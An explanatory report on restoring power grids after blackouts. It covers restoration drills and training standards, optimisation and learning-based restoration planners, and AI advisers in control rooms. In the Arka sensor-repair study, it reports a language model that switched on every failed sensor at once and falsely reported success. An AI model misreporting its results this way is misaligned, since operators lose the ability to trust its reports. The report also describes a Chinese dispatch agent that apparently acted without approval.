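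The 2016 review describes what happens in a drill. FERC started the review in September 2014 with NERC and its regional bodies, and did not intend it as enforcement. The team chose nine companies with significant responsibilities for the grid as a representative sample. It read their plans, discussed recent drills with them and watched several drills, some led by reliability coordinators it does not name. Large companies with federal reviewers in the room may do better than a small company on its own, so the review probably describes good practice more than typical practice.

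Planning for a drill starts several months ahead. The companies usually hold drills in spring and autumn, when demand is lower and more operators are free. Drill coordinators from the different companies go through the scenario together to identify where neighbours will have to work with each other and what could disrupt the drill. Operators take classes on restoration beforehand. Some organisers also invite power plant staff, which companies that had done so found made the drill more realistic.

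The drill scenario specifies how much of the grid is dead. A whole region may be blacked out, or part of it may have broken into islands. In one type of scenario, in use by 2016, some companies also lose SCADA to a cyberattack.

Most companies have their operators rehearse on a training simulator. Its model of the grid comes from snapshots of real conditions, and in many cases operators use the same programs as on an ordinary shift. When someone closes a breaker or starts a generator, the simulator recalculates the state of the grid and shows the result. Companies also hold tabletop exercises, in which operators talk through what they would do. EOP-006-3 seems to allow either, but FERC and NERC found tabletop exercises less realistic than the simulator.

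Early in the drill, participants test their main and backup telephones and messaging systems. The reliability coordinator then concentrates on getting outside power to the nuclear plants. Grid operators identify the black start units in their areas and agree on a path to each plant. In some drills, the power had to come from a neighbour's territory and cross several companies' networks.

Phone calls are a large part of the exercise. In the drills led by reliability coordinators, the reviewers heard several conference calls about obstacles, and the coordinators kept a shared line open for all participating grid operators. In one drill, companies also reported their progress on forms, which the coordinator's staff used to update their own model. Such forms can cover the number of islands, the load restored, the spare capacity on each island and the largest single failure it might suffer. Some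 companies update electronic maps within about an hour, while others mark restored lines on a map board. A coordinator can therefore be making decisions from outdated information, as would happen in a real restart.

Meanwhile, the operators at the grid companies build up their islands. They start generators to hold the frequency, switch equipment to control the voltage, and look for chances to connect to a neighbour. The reliability coordinator usually recommends which connections to make first, based on the grid's layout and how close each one is to a stable supply. In some drills, operators restored the high-voltage backbone early, along several cranking paths, and then supplied the islands from it.

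The organisers also introduce unexpected faults, which they call injects. A major line may drop out, a generator or a whole cranking path may be unavailable, a substation battery may go flat, or the control room may lose contact with a crew. These faults come closest to exercising judgment, because the operator has to change a plan that was working a minute ago. How well they test judgment depends on who chooses them. A rushed organiser might take out a line that has an obvious detour, while someone who knows the network could cut off the only strong supply to an island just after operators have connected a large town, much as the Moroccan line failed in 2025.

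After a drill, participants report what went wrong and correct their plans, and the organisers use their comments to prepare the next drill. In one drill, grid operators reported problems with their black start plans, the simulator, and coordination between companies.

FERC and NERC found the restoration plans mostly thorough and the training requirements clear and effective. Their main criticism of the drills was that grid operators might not get enough practice at the final stage, when they return control to the balancing authority, because organisers usually left it until late in the session. Some companies' plans also gave little guidance on when to hand over control and who had to agree. They recommended requiring training on this step, and NERC added the requirement to EOP-005-3.

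They also recommended that companies without recent experience of a blackout talk to those that had been through one, since there is "no substitute for experience".

### What a drill can't show

No grid operator blacks out a region for practice, so a drill can include only what someone has built into the simulator. The instructor or the software sets the size of the cold load surge, and a breaker that would stick in real life closes every time unless someone has set it to fail. Training simulators also usually model the slower changes in voltage and frequency but leave out the first fraction of a second after a breaker closes, so they might never show transformer inrush like that at Quarantine in South Australia.

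Operators in a drill also know the date in advance, have recently had a class, and have colleagues looking after the real grid. Spain's restoration kept control rooms busy for more than fifteen hours, and a drill that ends at five in the afternoon doesn't show how well someone judges an island's stability at three in the morning. Trainees can open any breaker from the simulator, while in a real restoration someone may have to drive to it.

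Live tests can close part of the gap. A company can take a cranking path out of normal service, energise it from the black start unit, and measure the voltage rise and inrush. It can then start the pumps at the next plant, followed by that plant's generator, and run the two generators together as a small island. Each step lets the company measure what it had previously assumed. The tests also bring plant staff, field crews and control room staff together to work on real equipment, which matters most for manual switching and knowledge of their own network.

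A live test helps only if staff do what they would do in a blackout. Quarantine passed its test because the test used a gentler switching order. Testing a path also takes lines out of the working grid and risks spreading a fault, so a company will probably choose a quiet day and a simple route. It is also unlikely to cut off a town for six hours in January to measure its cold load. Even a very good live test would therefore not include several islands growing at once, with uncertain demand and unreliable telephones.

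Operators occasionally get practice from a real storm, though companies cannot plan their training around one. In September 2008, Hurricane Gustav damaged so many high-voltage lines that part of the grid around Louisiana separated from the rest and became an electrical island. Operators noticed the separation because phasor measurement units recorded the island's frequency diverging from the rest of the grid's. The island ran alone for about 33 hours before they reconnected it, which gave the people on shift more experience of running an island than years of annual drills could.

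### How Europe and Britain differ

Like the American standards, the EU's regulation on emergency and restoration requires black start tests at least every three years and checks of the restoration plan at least every five. It also requires yearly tests of communication systems and of the move to a backup control room. A companion regulation on system operation covers the training and certification of control-room staff. The black start failures in Spain suggest that testing every three years does not guarantee that a black start will work.

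Britain has added a target for how quickly power must be restored. NESO's limits are 24 hours for 60 percent of demand and five days for all of it. As of early December 2026, the deadline for meeting these limits was a few weeks away. The North American restoration standards set no time limit for restoring power.

Britain can't black out a region such as Scotland to prove that it meets its restoration target, so NESO has to rely on models, tests of individual plants and exercises. Any estimate of restoration time must assume how quickly people make decisions and carry out switching, so the target gives NESO a reason to time its operators in drills. American companies have less reason to time theirs, because a reliability coordinator meets its obligation by holding the drill, however long the simulated restoration takes.

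### Skill or attendance

EOP-005-3 requires companies to keep a copy of the training material as evidence of their control-room operators' yearly training. For field crews and black start plant staff, they must also keep the dates and length of the training. The severity of a violation depends on how many topics the company left out or how many people it failed to train. Failing to train more than 15 percent of the field staff who needed it is a violation of the most severe class. A reliability coordinator that holds one drill instead of two commits a moderate violation. A company meets the requirement to take part in a drill even if its operators black out their island three times during it.

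In the earlier version of EOP-005, the purpose of the training was "to assure the proper execution" of the restoration plan. NERC deleted those words in 2017 because it thought the list of topics made them redundant, and the change probably made little practical difference. NERC also removed a separate instruction to fall back on broader strategies when the plan can't be carried out, because it thought another requirement covered this. It stressed that grid operators could still depart from their plans. The standard therefore lets operators use their judgment, but it doesn't require anyone to assess how well they do so.

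The certificate exam and the task check in PER-005-2 both assess what an operator can do, but the exam mainly tests knowledge, and companies need to verify each task only once unless the task changes. If an operator shows at 25 that they can join two islands, the standard doesn't require anyone to check whether they still can at 45. If AI-assisted dispatch did erode operators' skills, a company could still meet all of these training requirements, and its compliance records wouldn't show the decline.

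## How software plans a restoration

A restoration planner is software that computes the order in which to start plants, energise lines and reconnect load. Engineers can use it months before a blackout to write or check a restoration plan. Operators could also use it during a blackout, when the written plan no longer fits. The software would then make some of the decisions that operators practise in drills. How much it could do depends on what information people must give it first.

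### Turning a restart into a calculation

Planning software needs data on which lines, transformers and breakers work and whether any part of the network is still live. For each plant, it needs the power required to start it, the time from receiving that power to first output, and the minimum and maximum output. It also needs an estimate of how much power each block of customers will draw.

The unknowns are what to switch on and when. Let x(i,t) be 1 if component i is live at step t and 0 if it is not, where a component can be a line, a transformer, a generator or a block of customers. Other unknowns, such as the output P(g,t) of generator g, can take any value within a range. Engineers call a problem that mixes yes-or-no choices with ordinary numbers a mixed-integer program. The usual objective is to supply as much important load as possible, as early as possible:

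maximise Σ w(d) × L(d) × x(d,t), summed over all loads d and steps t

Here L(d) is the size of a load and w(d) is its priority, so a hospital might count ten times as much as a car park. The plan must also obey constraints such as these:

| Constraint | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A live component stays live | x(i,t) ≥ x(i,t−1) |
| Operators switch on one component per step | Σ [x(i,t) − x(i,t−1)] ≤ 1 |
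| A component can go live only next to a live one | x(i,t) ≤ n(i,t−1) |
| Generation matches load plus start-up power | Σ P(g,t) = Σ L(d) x(d,t) + Σ C(g) s(g,t) |
| Running plants stay within their limits | Pmin(g) u(g,t) ≤ P(g,t) ≤ Pmax(g) u(g,t) |
| Lines stay within their ratings | −Fmax(l) x(l,t) ≤ F(l,t) ≤ Fmax(l) x(l,t) |
| No step pulls the frequency too low | ΔP(t) ≤ ΔPmax(t) |

In these rules, n(i,t−1) is the number of live components next to i one step earlier. The switch s(g,t) is 1 while plant g draws its start-up power C(g), and u(g,t) is 1 once the plant is running. F(l,t) is the flow on line l, and ΔP(t) is the extra demand that step t puts on the running generators. Full versions balance power at every point where lines meet, which also determines the flows.

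People have to choose the software's objective, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Virginillo, Derviškadić and Paolone (2025), in *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics*, maximise the energy delivered to customers and ignore cost, because the electricity market would not be running. Zou and colleagues give generators far more weight than loads, because each new generator makes the island sturdier.

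The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of components. Operators could in principle energise 20 components in 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, different orders. Most are impossible because they energise something with no live neighbour. In one check, Virginillo and colleagues counted 70.6 billion ways to choose the first ten steps on a small network. Only 240,800 respected the connections between components, and 183,317 of those also kept generation and power flows within limits. None of these plans beat the one that a commercial solver had found in 0.79 seconds. Such solvers save time by discarding whole groups of plans that they can prove are no better than the best one found so far.

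### Two plants and one missing fact

Suppose a 40-megawatt hydro unit is the only generator running. It can start plant A, which needs 20 megawatts and supplies 100 after an hour, or plant B, which needs 35 megawatts and supplies 250 after three hours. Starting both at once would take 55 megawatts, so one has to wait until the other is running. The operator wants as much energy as possible from the two plants over the first six hours, and customers can use all of it.

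| Order | Energy from A | Energy from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B after 1 hour | 5 h × 100 MW = 500 MWh | 2 h × 250 MW = 500 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
| B first, then A after 3 hours | 2 h × 100 MW = 200 MWh | 3 h × 250 MW = 750 MWh | 950 MWh |
| A first, but B is then locked out | 5 h × 100 MW = 500 MWh | 0 | 500 MWh |

A planner with only the figures in the question would start with A. But B may be a steam plant whose turbine is cooling, and staff can't restart it that day unless they begin at once. In that case, starting with A yields only 500 megawatt-hours, while starting with B still yields 950. An engineer could add this limit to the program in one line, but finding out about it is harder because the plant's database entry may record only a three-hour start-up time.

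The operator may know only that a lockout is possible. If its probability is p, starting with A yields 1,000 − 500p megawatt-hours on average, which beats 950 only when p is below 10 percent. Stochastic planners use averages like this one. Robust planners prepare for the worst case, so they would start with B however unlikely the lockout was. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* warns that this can make robust plans overcautious. With either method, someone has to include the possible lockout of B in the program's input.

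Finding out also takes time, and each hour of delay in starting the two plants loses 350 megawatt-hours. If the operator starts neither plant until B's staff answer the phone, a wait of more than about nine minutes loses more energy than the better order could gain, so it is much better if someone in the control room already knows.

A wrong figure can do as much damage as a missing one. If the river is low and the hydro unit can supply only 30 megawatts, it can't start B. An operator who followed a plan that began with B would probably trip the hydro unit, the only generator running.

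### Keeping the frequency within limits

A planner that only balances generation and load can produce a plan that would collapse the island. Virginillo and colleagues tested their planner on a standard nine-bus model network. Without a frequency limit, the solver took 2.44 seconds and produced a plan that put five blocks of customers, 185 megawatts in all, on a single 200-megawatt generator. When they simulated connecting the first three blocks, the frequency fell below their 48-hertz limit.

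They then added the generators' behaviour to the calculation, in steps of a fifth of a second. The new plan began with smaller blocks and added a second generator after three blocks instead of five. It also ran the island above 50 hertz before adding load, much as trainees learn to do in PJM's exercise. Elia, the Belgian grid operator, plans to run its grid at 51 hertz early in a restart, but its reason is to keep solar plants from feeding in unpredictable power.

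The better plan took 12.3 hours to compute and covered 12 minutes of restoration. Virginillo and colleagues point out that most such planners are meant to be used in advance, when an overnight calculation is acceptable. A calculation that long would not help an operator who has just learned that a transformer is damaged.

Zou and colleagues avoid most of this work with a formula for the largest imbalance an island can take. If we leave out the lag in the turbines and any help from batteries, it reduces to

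ΔPmax = √(4HSrΔf / f)

where H is the inertia constant, S the running capacity, r the rate at which the plants can together raise their output, Δf the permitted dip and f the normal frequency. Take the imaginary 200-MVA island again, with H at 4 seconds, and allow a dip of 1 hertz. If its plants can add 5 megawatts a second, it can take a block of about 18 megawatts. If they can add only 1 megawatt a second, the limit is 8. The usual 5 percent rule would allow 10 megawatts either way, which is needlessly strict for the fast plants and too much for the slow ones.

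Zou and colleagues also used a nine-bus network, with blocks of 3 to 16 megawatts and a switching action every two minutes. With no frequency limit, the plan caused frequency dips of more than 3 hertz. The 5 percent rule still allowed dips of 2 hertz, while their method kept them within 1 hertz. Adding a 10-megawatt battery cut the restoration time from 94 minutes to 50, but some dips then went slightly past the limit because the formula is approximate.

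Neither planner models voltage or reactive power, so neither would detect the danger of energising the imaginary island's 100-kilometre line. Both groups intend to add voltage limits. For now, engineers would have to check every plan with another program before anyone used it.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does the slow computation before the blackout. A program tries different switching actions in a simulator, receives a score for each and gradually learns which tend to score well. After training, it can respond almost at once.

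In *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration*, Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar (2025) divided two model distribution networks into areas and trained a separate program, or agent, to control the switches in each area. The score used in training rose as important customers got power back, and fell with energy losses and breaches of the voltage, current and generation limits.

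The smaller network had 123 buses and five agents, and the larger had about 8,500 nodes and ten agents. The method restored 95.6 percent of the available power on the smaller network and 96.2 percent on the larger, compared with 83 and 80 percent for the best of seven other learning methods. Training on the larger network took six and a half hours, after which each decision took about 33 milliseconds.

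Those percentages are shares of the 2,400 kilowatts of local generation, although Dolatyabi and colleagues also describe them as shares of "available load". Customers on the larger network needed 25,000 kilowatts, so only about 9 percent of their demand was met, compared with about 76 percent on the smaller network. Better switching could have added very little, because the local plants were already running at almost full output.

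Breaching a limit only lowers an agent's score, so training alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action. The agents also had full readings from their own areas. Missing readings and poor communications are both likely in a real blackout, but the researchers left them to future work.

### Language models that call other programs

A language model can read a description of a damaged network and suggest what to do, but it is unreliable at calculating power flows. Researchers therefore use it to propose, choose or explain plans, and have it call conventional programs for the calculations.

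*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) divides the work among several agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At each step, ordinary software lists the permitted actions, such as connecting a load, repairing a line, closing a switch or starting a small generator. One agent drafts four to six short plans from that list. A power-flow program tries each plan on a copy of the network and reports any overload or voltage problem. Another agent picks a plan, the system carries out only its first action, and the process repeats from the new state.

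They tested it on networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses, with 25 simulated outages each and a limit of either ten or fifteen actions. In all six tests it restored 3 to 31 percent more priority-weighted load than a conventional tree search, and it beat two reinforcement learning programs by wider margins. A single agent that did all the reasoning in one call also did worse.

The runs took 26 minutes on average. The longest, on the largest network, took 48 minutes for fifteen actions, or about three minutes per action. Spain's operators averaged one remote switching operation every eight seconds, so a system this slow could advise only on the larger decisions.

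An agent writes an explanation for each choice. In the published example, it explains that the load at bus 5 should be connected first because this restores a critical customer without overloading anything, and because the other plans restored less. An operator could check each reason, but an explanation can include only facts the program has. For the two plants above, it could correctly state A's 50-megawatt-hour advantage and still omit the lockout.

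Arka and colleagues tested the language model in their system for choosing which failed grid sensors to repair. Its reasons for eight decisions all agreed with those a person had written, though they call this a check of faithfulness rather than a user study. When they removed the optimisation program and let the model allocate the repairs, it improved coverage by only 20 to 30 percent before reaching the step limit. When asked to solve the problem in one reply, it switched on every failed sensor at once and reported success.

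Even with its tools, their system struggled when the damage was worst. On the 57-bus network with 70 percent of sensors out, it matched the optimisation program alone. With 90 percent out, about 22 percent of runs ended unfinished, some because the allowance for repairs was too small and others because the model stopped early or reached its output limit. Operators would need the most help when damage is this severe, and the optimisation program alone would have been the safer choice.

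*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a problem engineers could meet while restoring a grid, though not on restoration itself, despite its name. A power-flow program sometimes finds no solution, and someone has to work out why. The researchers gave seven language models 46 such cases on each of two test grids, all caused by too little reactive power. Models that could inspect the grid and see the effect of each change generally solved more cases than models that had to propose every change at once.

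Mansutti and colleagues found that using several agents raised cost without a consistent benefit, whereas Chowdhury and Li found a clear benefit. The results probably differ because Chowdhury and Li's single agent had to do everything in one call, while the single agent in RestoreBench could work step by step. Mansutti and colleagues also ran each combination only once and counted a case as solved even if some voltages ended up outside normal limits, which an operator on a weak island could not accept.

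None of these six studies had working control-room operators use the software. Grid companies had some part in two of them. One of Virginillo's co-authors works for Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator. Hydro One, which owns most of Ontario's transmission network, helped fund the study by Zou and colleagues.

### What grid companies already have

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US organisation that utilities fund, has also developed a restoration planner, the System Restoration Navigator. Cordova, Hooshyar and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Online Decision Support Framework for Power System Restoration* as a tool that can suggest the best plan after a complete or partial blackout. It works towards milestones, such as getting power to a particular generator. Another EPRI program, Optimal Blackstart Capability, helps companies judge whether they have enough black start units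 and where to put new ones.

EPRI's *Emergency Operations and Blackstart* lists developing, validating and testing restoration plans among the tasks its future tools should help with. Engineers do most of this work before a blackout. They can spend a week on it, compare the result with a detailed simulation and ask plant staff whether the figures are right. The operator then receives an ordinary written plan and doesn't have to decide during a blackout whether to trust the software.

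Grid companies seem to have adopted such tools slowly. Virginillo and colleagues, citing a 2017 industry report, say advanced planners are uncommon. Grid operators usually simulate a path they have already chosen and use rules of thumb for adding load. *Advanced Techniques of Power System Restoration and Practical Applications in Transmission Grids* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2020) mentions several utilities that had proposed planners based on dynamic programming, an older method that could not handle large networks or real-time use. Both accounts are several years old, so more companies may use planners now.

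### Britain's trials on real equipment

Britain's Distributed ReStart project tested automation for building an island from small plants on the local network and keeping it stable, rather than for planning the restart of a whole grid. National Grid ESO, the predecessor of NESO, began the project in 2019 with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI.

The project ran three live trials in Scotland. In April 2022, staff used a 13-MVA hydro generator in Galloway to energise the network up to 275 kilovolts, according to National Grid ESO. That summer, they used a 53-MVA biomass generator near Chapelcross to energise it up to 400 kilovolts. In June 2023, they used a battery at Redhouse. National Grid ESO's *The critical role of innovation in delivering a net zero…* reports that the battery started and controlled power islands and energised both the distribution and transmission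 networks, which it calls a world first.

These islands are harder to run by hand than one built around a large power station. The plants are smaller and many have no spinning mass, so operators have to add load in smaller blocks. The demand of a few hundred homes is also less predictable than that of a town. Utility Week quotes one of the project's three independent advisers, who said that "you could easily overwhelm distribution control room staff" with so much equipment and information.

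The project therefore had General Electric build a prototype controller. According to NESO, it can adjust plants in less than a second when a block of customers is reconnected, and it also balances generation and demand over longer periods. No person could make the sub-second adjustments fast enough. The controller also creates and stabilises an island automatically, but, in NESO's words, "with control room engineer direction".

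The trials provide stronger evidence about the plants than about the controller. Hydro and biomass plants and a battery all energised real lines. The team tested the controller at the factory and planned further tests on a simulator at the National HVDC Centre, a research facility for high-voltage equipment. NESO also planned to use the controller at Redhouse to keep the island within its voltage and frequency limits. People from the industry rehearsed the new division of work in desktop exercises. The rest of Britain had power throughout, and staff knew the date and had prepared the site.

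### When the planner has the wrong facts

Planning software relies on its network data being correct, but control-room displays are unreliable after a collapse. A missing reading at least prompts someone to ask about it, whereas a false one can go straight into the calculation and produce a plan optimized for the wrong network conditions. Recalculating after every step, as several of these planners do, doesn't help if the same false reading is used each time.

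Load estimates are a particular weakness of these planners, which treat the size of each block as known. In the simplified formula above, the dip in frequency grows with the square of the imbalance, so if cold load pickup makes a block twice as large as estimated, the dip is four times as deep. A step designed to lower the frequency by 1 hertz could then lower it by 4, although on a real island, relays would start to disconnect customers or generators well before that. An operator who suspects that a district will draw more than its forecast should override the plan.

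Planning software could help most when the grid is damaged. Stamber, Arguello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Threats* that a black start plan has to fit the constraints that the disruption imposes. Once crews have reported the damage, an engineer can mark the damaged components as unavailable and rerun the program. A good solver may then find a route that a tired operator would miss.

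The software still needs a realistic estimate of how long repairs will take. In Chowdhury and Li's tests, repairing a line used up one action, the same as connecting a load, but some repairs in South Australia in 2016 took days.

The stored model of the network can also be out of date, for instance if it still includes a transformer that is away for repair. Sometimes a fact the plan needs isn't in any database. A planner in South Australia would probably have treated the Quarantine plant as a reliable black start unit, because it had passed its test.

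Learning programs also have few real restarts to learn from, and each grid has its own plants and lines, so researchers simulate outages. Chowdhury and Li trained their reinforcement learning programs on 200 simulated outages for each network, varying the loads and failed lines but never the basic layout. Programs trained this way also learn the simulator's errors. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* warns that forecasts learned from data may do poorly in situations unlike those in the data, and a national blackout is likely to be one.

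### Whether the planner would still be running

Planning software also needs electricity, and often a working connection. Chowdhury and Li used GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's online service, so a control room using their system would need a link to a distant data centre when it might have trouble reaching its own substations. Companies can download some of the models that Mansutti and colleagues tested, such as Kimi K2.5, and run them on their own servers. That removes the need for an outside link, but the control centre's backup supply then has to power those servers and their cooling.

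Conventional planning software is easier to keep running in a blackout. Virginillo and colleagues used a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, which a control centre's emergency generator could easily power. But their calculation took 12.3 hours, more than half of the 24-hour minimum that PJM sets for backup power at control centres.

Even if the computer works, it needs readings. Without SCADA, someone would have to type in readings phoned in from the field. That might be worthwhile when choosing between two plants, but probably not for every switching step.

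Placing the computing near the equipment makes restoration less dependent on one control centre. The review of renewable black starts recommends this to avoid communication delays and single points of failure. A local controller still has to communicate with the plants it balances, so NESO's *Final Findings and Proposals for Electricity System Restoration from DERs* (2023) covers telecommunications as well as the controller and the plants. Some events could disable both the controller and its links. EPRI warns that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage communications and the electronic devices that protect and control the grid.

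A restoration plan that engineers computed and printed last month would still be available after a blackout. But it would not account for a transformer that failed this morning, so the operator would have to work out a route around it.

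## What AI does in grid control rooms today

Restoration-planning software may go unused for decades, so it changes little about an operator's routine work. Operators would use AI-assisted dispatch on every shift, and how much of their work it takes over depends on how much of the process it completes before a person steps in.

When a line is heading for an overload on a hot afternoon, what the software does depends on the level of automation. At the lowest level, it forecasts the demand that will cause the overload, and the operator works out the rest. At the next level, it also condenses the forty alarms that follow into a single message about the line. Above that, it recommends cutting a plant's output by 60 megawatts and waits for the operator's approval. At the highest level, it sends the command itself.

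Control rooms have long used automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds without a person approving each change. But it does one narrow job by a fixed rule, and people still make most of the other decisions. Machine learning could move more of those decisions to software.

### Forecasting comes first

ERCOT's August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes two machine-learning tools in use at the Texas grid operator. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts how much power large flexible customers will use. Both update every hour and look up to a week ahead. The tool averages predictions from seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. ERCOT was also building a tool to find wrong market prices caused by faulty input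 data, because some errors could go unnoticed for over six months.

Uses of AI closer to the operator's own decisions were only possibilities at that date. ERCOT thought language models could recommend actions in an emergency, such as disconnecting customers. It also listed restoration after a blackout among the power industry's possible uses for reinforcement learning. ERCOT was going slowly because much of its data was incomplete or scattered, few of its staff were ready to build machine-learning tools, and NERC's security rules limited its use of cloud computing. PJM had come to a similar view after its own trials, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

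*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) still gives maintenance and demand forecasting as its examples of what utilities do with AI. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. That is a serious problem for a control room, because investigators will want to know why someone opened a particular breaker.

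As of July, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy, was funding tools to help manage the grid and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Funding these tools does not mean that control rooms are close to using them. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported on 3 December that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning, but that project concerns planning how to connect new plants and customers.

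*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* gives the best overview for Europe. It summarises the results of a working group that CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up in 2022. The group, which drew 16 of its 27 members from European countries, finished in mid-2024. It studied five uses in detail, chosen partly for their maturity: forecasting renewable output, inspecting equipment from images, managing alarms, predicting whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, and relieving overloaded lines. These uses range from forecasting to advice. Britain's prototype restart controller goes beyond advice, but it has no part in daily dispatch.

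### How eGridGPT would advise an operator

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how an AI adviser might work in a control room. The researchers developed the adviser, eGridGPT, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. They present it partly as a remedy for floods of alarms. They estimate that in an emergency like the Texas storm of February 2021, operators can receive more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, instead of the usual 1,000 a day.

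The system would take in live measurements and alarms, forecasts, a model of the network, and the operating rules. An operator types a question, and a program called the orchestrator decides which tools to run. To check whether the grid would survive a particular fault, the orchestrator writes a short script that fetches the right files and starts a stability program. If the result shows one failure leading to others, it writes more code to test remedies, such as moving generation from one plant to another or switching a line.

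A digital twin then checks the proposed remedy. The twin is a software copy of the grid that starts from a snapshot of live conditions, and it is closely related to the simulator operators train on. The laboratory's copy of the western North American grid has 8,387 substations.

Suppose a line rated at 400 megawatts is carrying 420, and the language model proposes moving 60 megawatts of output from one plant to another. The change in the line's flow is roughly

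ΔF = −k × ΔP

where ΔP is the output moved and k is the share of it that had been flowing over this line. If k is one half, the flow falls by 30 megawatts to 390, and the proposal looks sound. The simulation then removes a neighbouring line that carries 200 megawatts. If two fifths of that power shifts onto the first line, it will carry 470, so the proposal fails. By the same arithmetic, the operator would need to move 200 megawatts to be safe in both cases.

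An experienced operator might have guessed that 60 was too little, but nobody can work through hundreds of such cases by hand. Kroposki's December 2025 slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, give a figure of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. Like a restoration planner, the check depends on an accurate network model.

Operators typically work with eight monitors each, plus large wall displays. Choi and colleagues want to replace much of the searching across these screens with one display that shows only the readings and options relevant to the problem. It would update as new measurements arrive, every 4 to 10 seconds.

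Kroposki shows how operators might approve actions in an alarm tool built on the same ideas. When several substations stop sending measurements, the tool displays a yes-or-no prompt to restart the data link. It displays similar prompts to rerun the power-flow calculation when lines are overloaded, and then to redispatch generation when frequency falls. Finally, it warns that demand will probably rise within two hours and displays the reasons an energy emergency may be coming, along with the NERC procedure for it.

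Those three questions look alike on the screen, but restarting a data link or repeating a calculation unnecessarily does little harm, while redispatching generation changes the output of real power plants. An operator who has just approved the first two may give the third too little thought, though nobody appears to have tested this with eGridGPT.

As of December 2025, eGridGPT was a research platform, and Kroposki lists a fully automated digital twin as the next step. Staff from ERCOT, Pacific Gas & Electric and other companies advised Choi and colleagues or reviewed their report, but Kroposki names no grid company that uses the system on live shifts. The laboratory intends it to run on a company's own computers, even on a laptop, because NERC's security rules did not allow cloud services for this work.

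### China's "virtual dispatchers"

Despite its title, the "virtual chief dispatcher" in Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang province, is an assistant. State Grid's local company developed it for the distribution network and calls it Qihang. It flags unusual readings, telephones people using an artificial voice, drafts switching orders at one click and sends out repair jobs. China Daily (2025) reports that on 30 July 2025, a few hours after a typhoon came ashore, a human dispatcher, Cai Yunjie, used Qihang to help deal with a tripped circuit.

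The company tried this arrangement in the nearby city of Pinghu and says dispatchers found information in 30 percent less time. It also says they handled critical operations over 40 percent more efficiently, which is hard to interpret without knowing how the company measured efficiency. By December 2025 it was extending Qihang to other county-level companies.

A pilot in Xinchang County, also in Zhejiang, goes further. On 12 June 2026, solar output there rose so high that power began to flow backwards through the local network. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning ordered hydropower units to stop. It also changed how two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines were running, which ended the backward flow.

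If that account is right, the agent acted without approval. But Xinhua Silk Road is part of a state news agency, and its short report leaves out much that an engineer would want to know, such as whether a dispatcher saw the commands before they went out and which actions the agent is forbidden to take. The stakes were also fairly low, because lines at these voltages serve a local area and a bad switching decision would be unlikely to black out a province.

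Elsewhere in China, dispatchers seem to use AI mostly to assist their decisions, according to 2026 comments by Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project for virtual power plants (groups of small plants, batteries and customers that run as one). In Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, Gao said one obstacle is that current law does not settle who is responsible when such a tool makes a mistake. Limited uses have still become fairly common. In Shenzhen, AI tools helped reduce peak demand more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025.

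Guangdong's grid company is helping to fund research on more capable assistants, including *Large language model-based power dispatch agent* (2026), which sets out a framework for one and discusses the problems still to solve. *Power system operational reliability evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that checks dispatch operations against grid rules, partly using real data from Guangdong. In tests published in May 2026, the model was right 90 percent of the time on average and took 5.6 to 7 seconds per check. At that rate, a dispatcher who checked 50 operations in a shift would get about five wrong verdicts. Newer models may well do better, but dispatchers will need a way to catch the remaining errors.

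Chinese-built software is also used in Chile. In April 2026, a system at the dispatch centre of the power company CGE responded to a weather alert with advice to prioritise lines on mountain routes and check that repair crews and spare parts were ready, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *A "Digital Brain" Energizes Chile's Power Grid* (2026). Saseendran's *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network* reported that Dubai's utility planned to put what it calls a "virtual engineer" into service in June 2026. The Jiaxing example suggests that such a title is a poor guide to what a system does.

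### Trust and over-reliance

An AI adviser is useless if operators trust it too little, and if they trust it too much, they stop checking it. ERCOT and eGridGPT's designers, Choi and colleagues, write mainly about too little trust. Choi and colleagues think operators will consider a recommendation when they can see the reasons for it, such as an expected change in demand. ERCOT blames slow adoption partly on models that nobody can interpret. Explanations should help operators trust an adviser, but they may do less to prevent excessive trust, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

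CIGRE, by contrast, warns that if people oversee fewer decisions on the grid, they may understand less about how AI-driven decisions affect it. It cites the World Economic Forum's concern that financial firms now rely too heavily on AI and give less weight to human judgment. The warning is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with finance, not on measurements of grid operators. CIGRE's working group did survey 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, but it asked about uses, barriers and what helps companies adopt AI. It ran the survey in late 2022 and early 2023, before most of today's language-model assistants existed.

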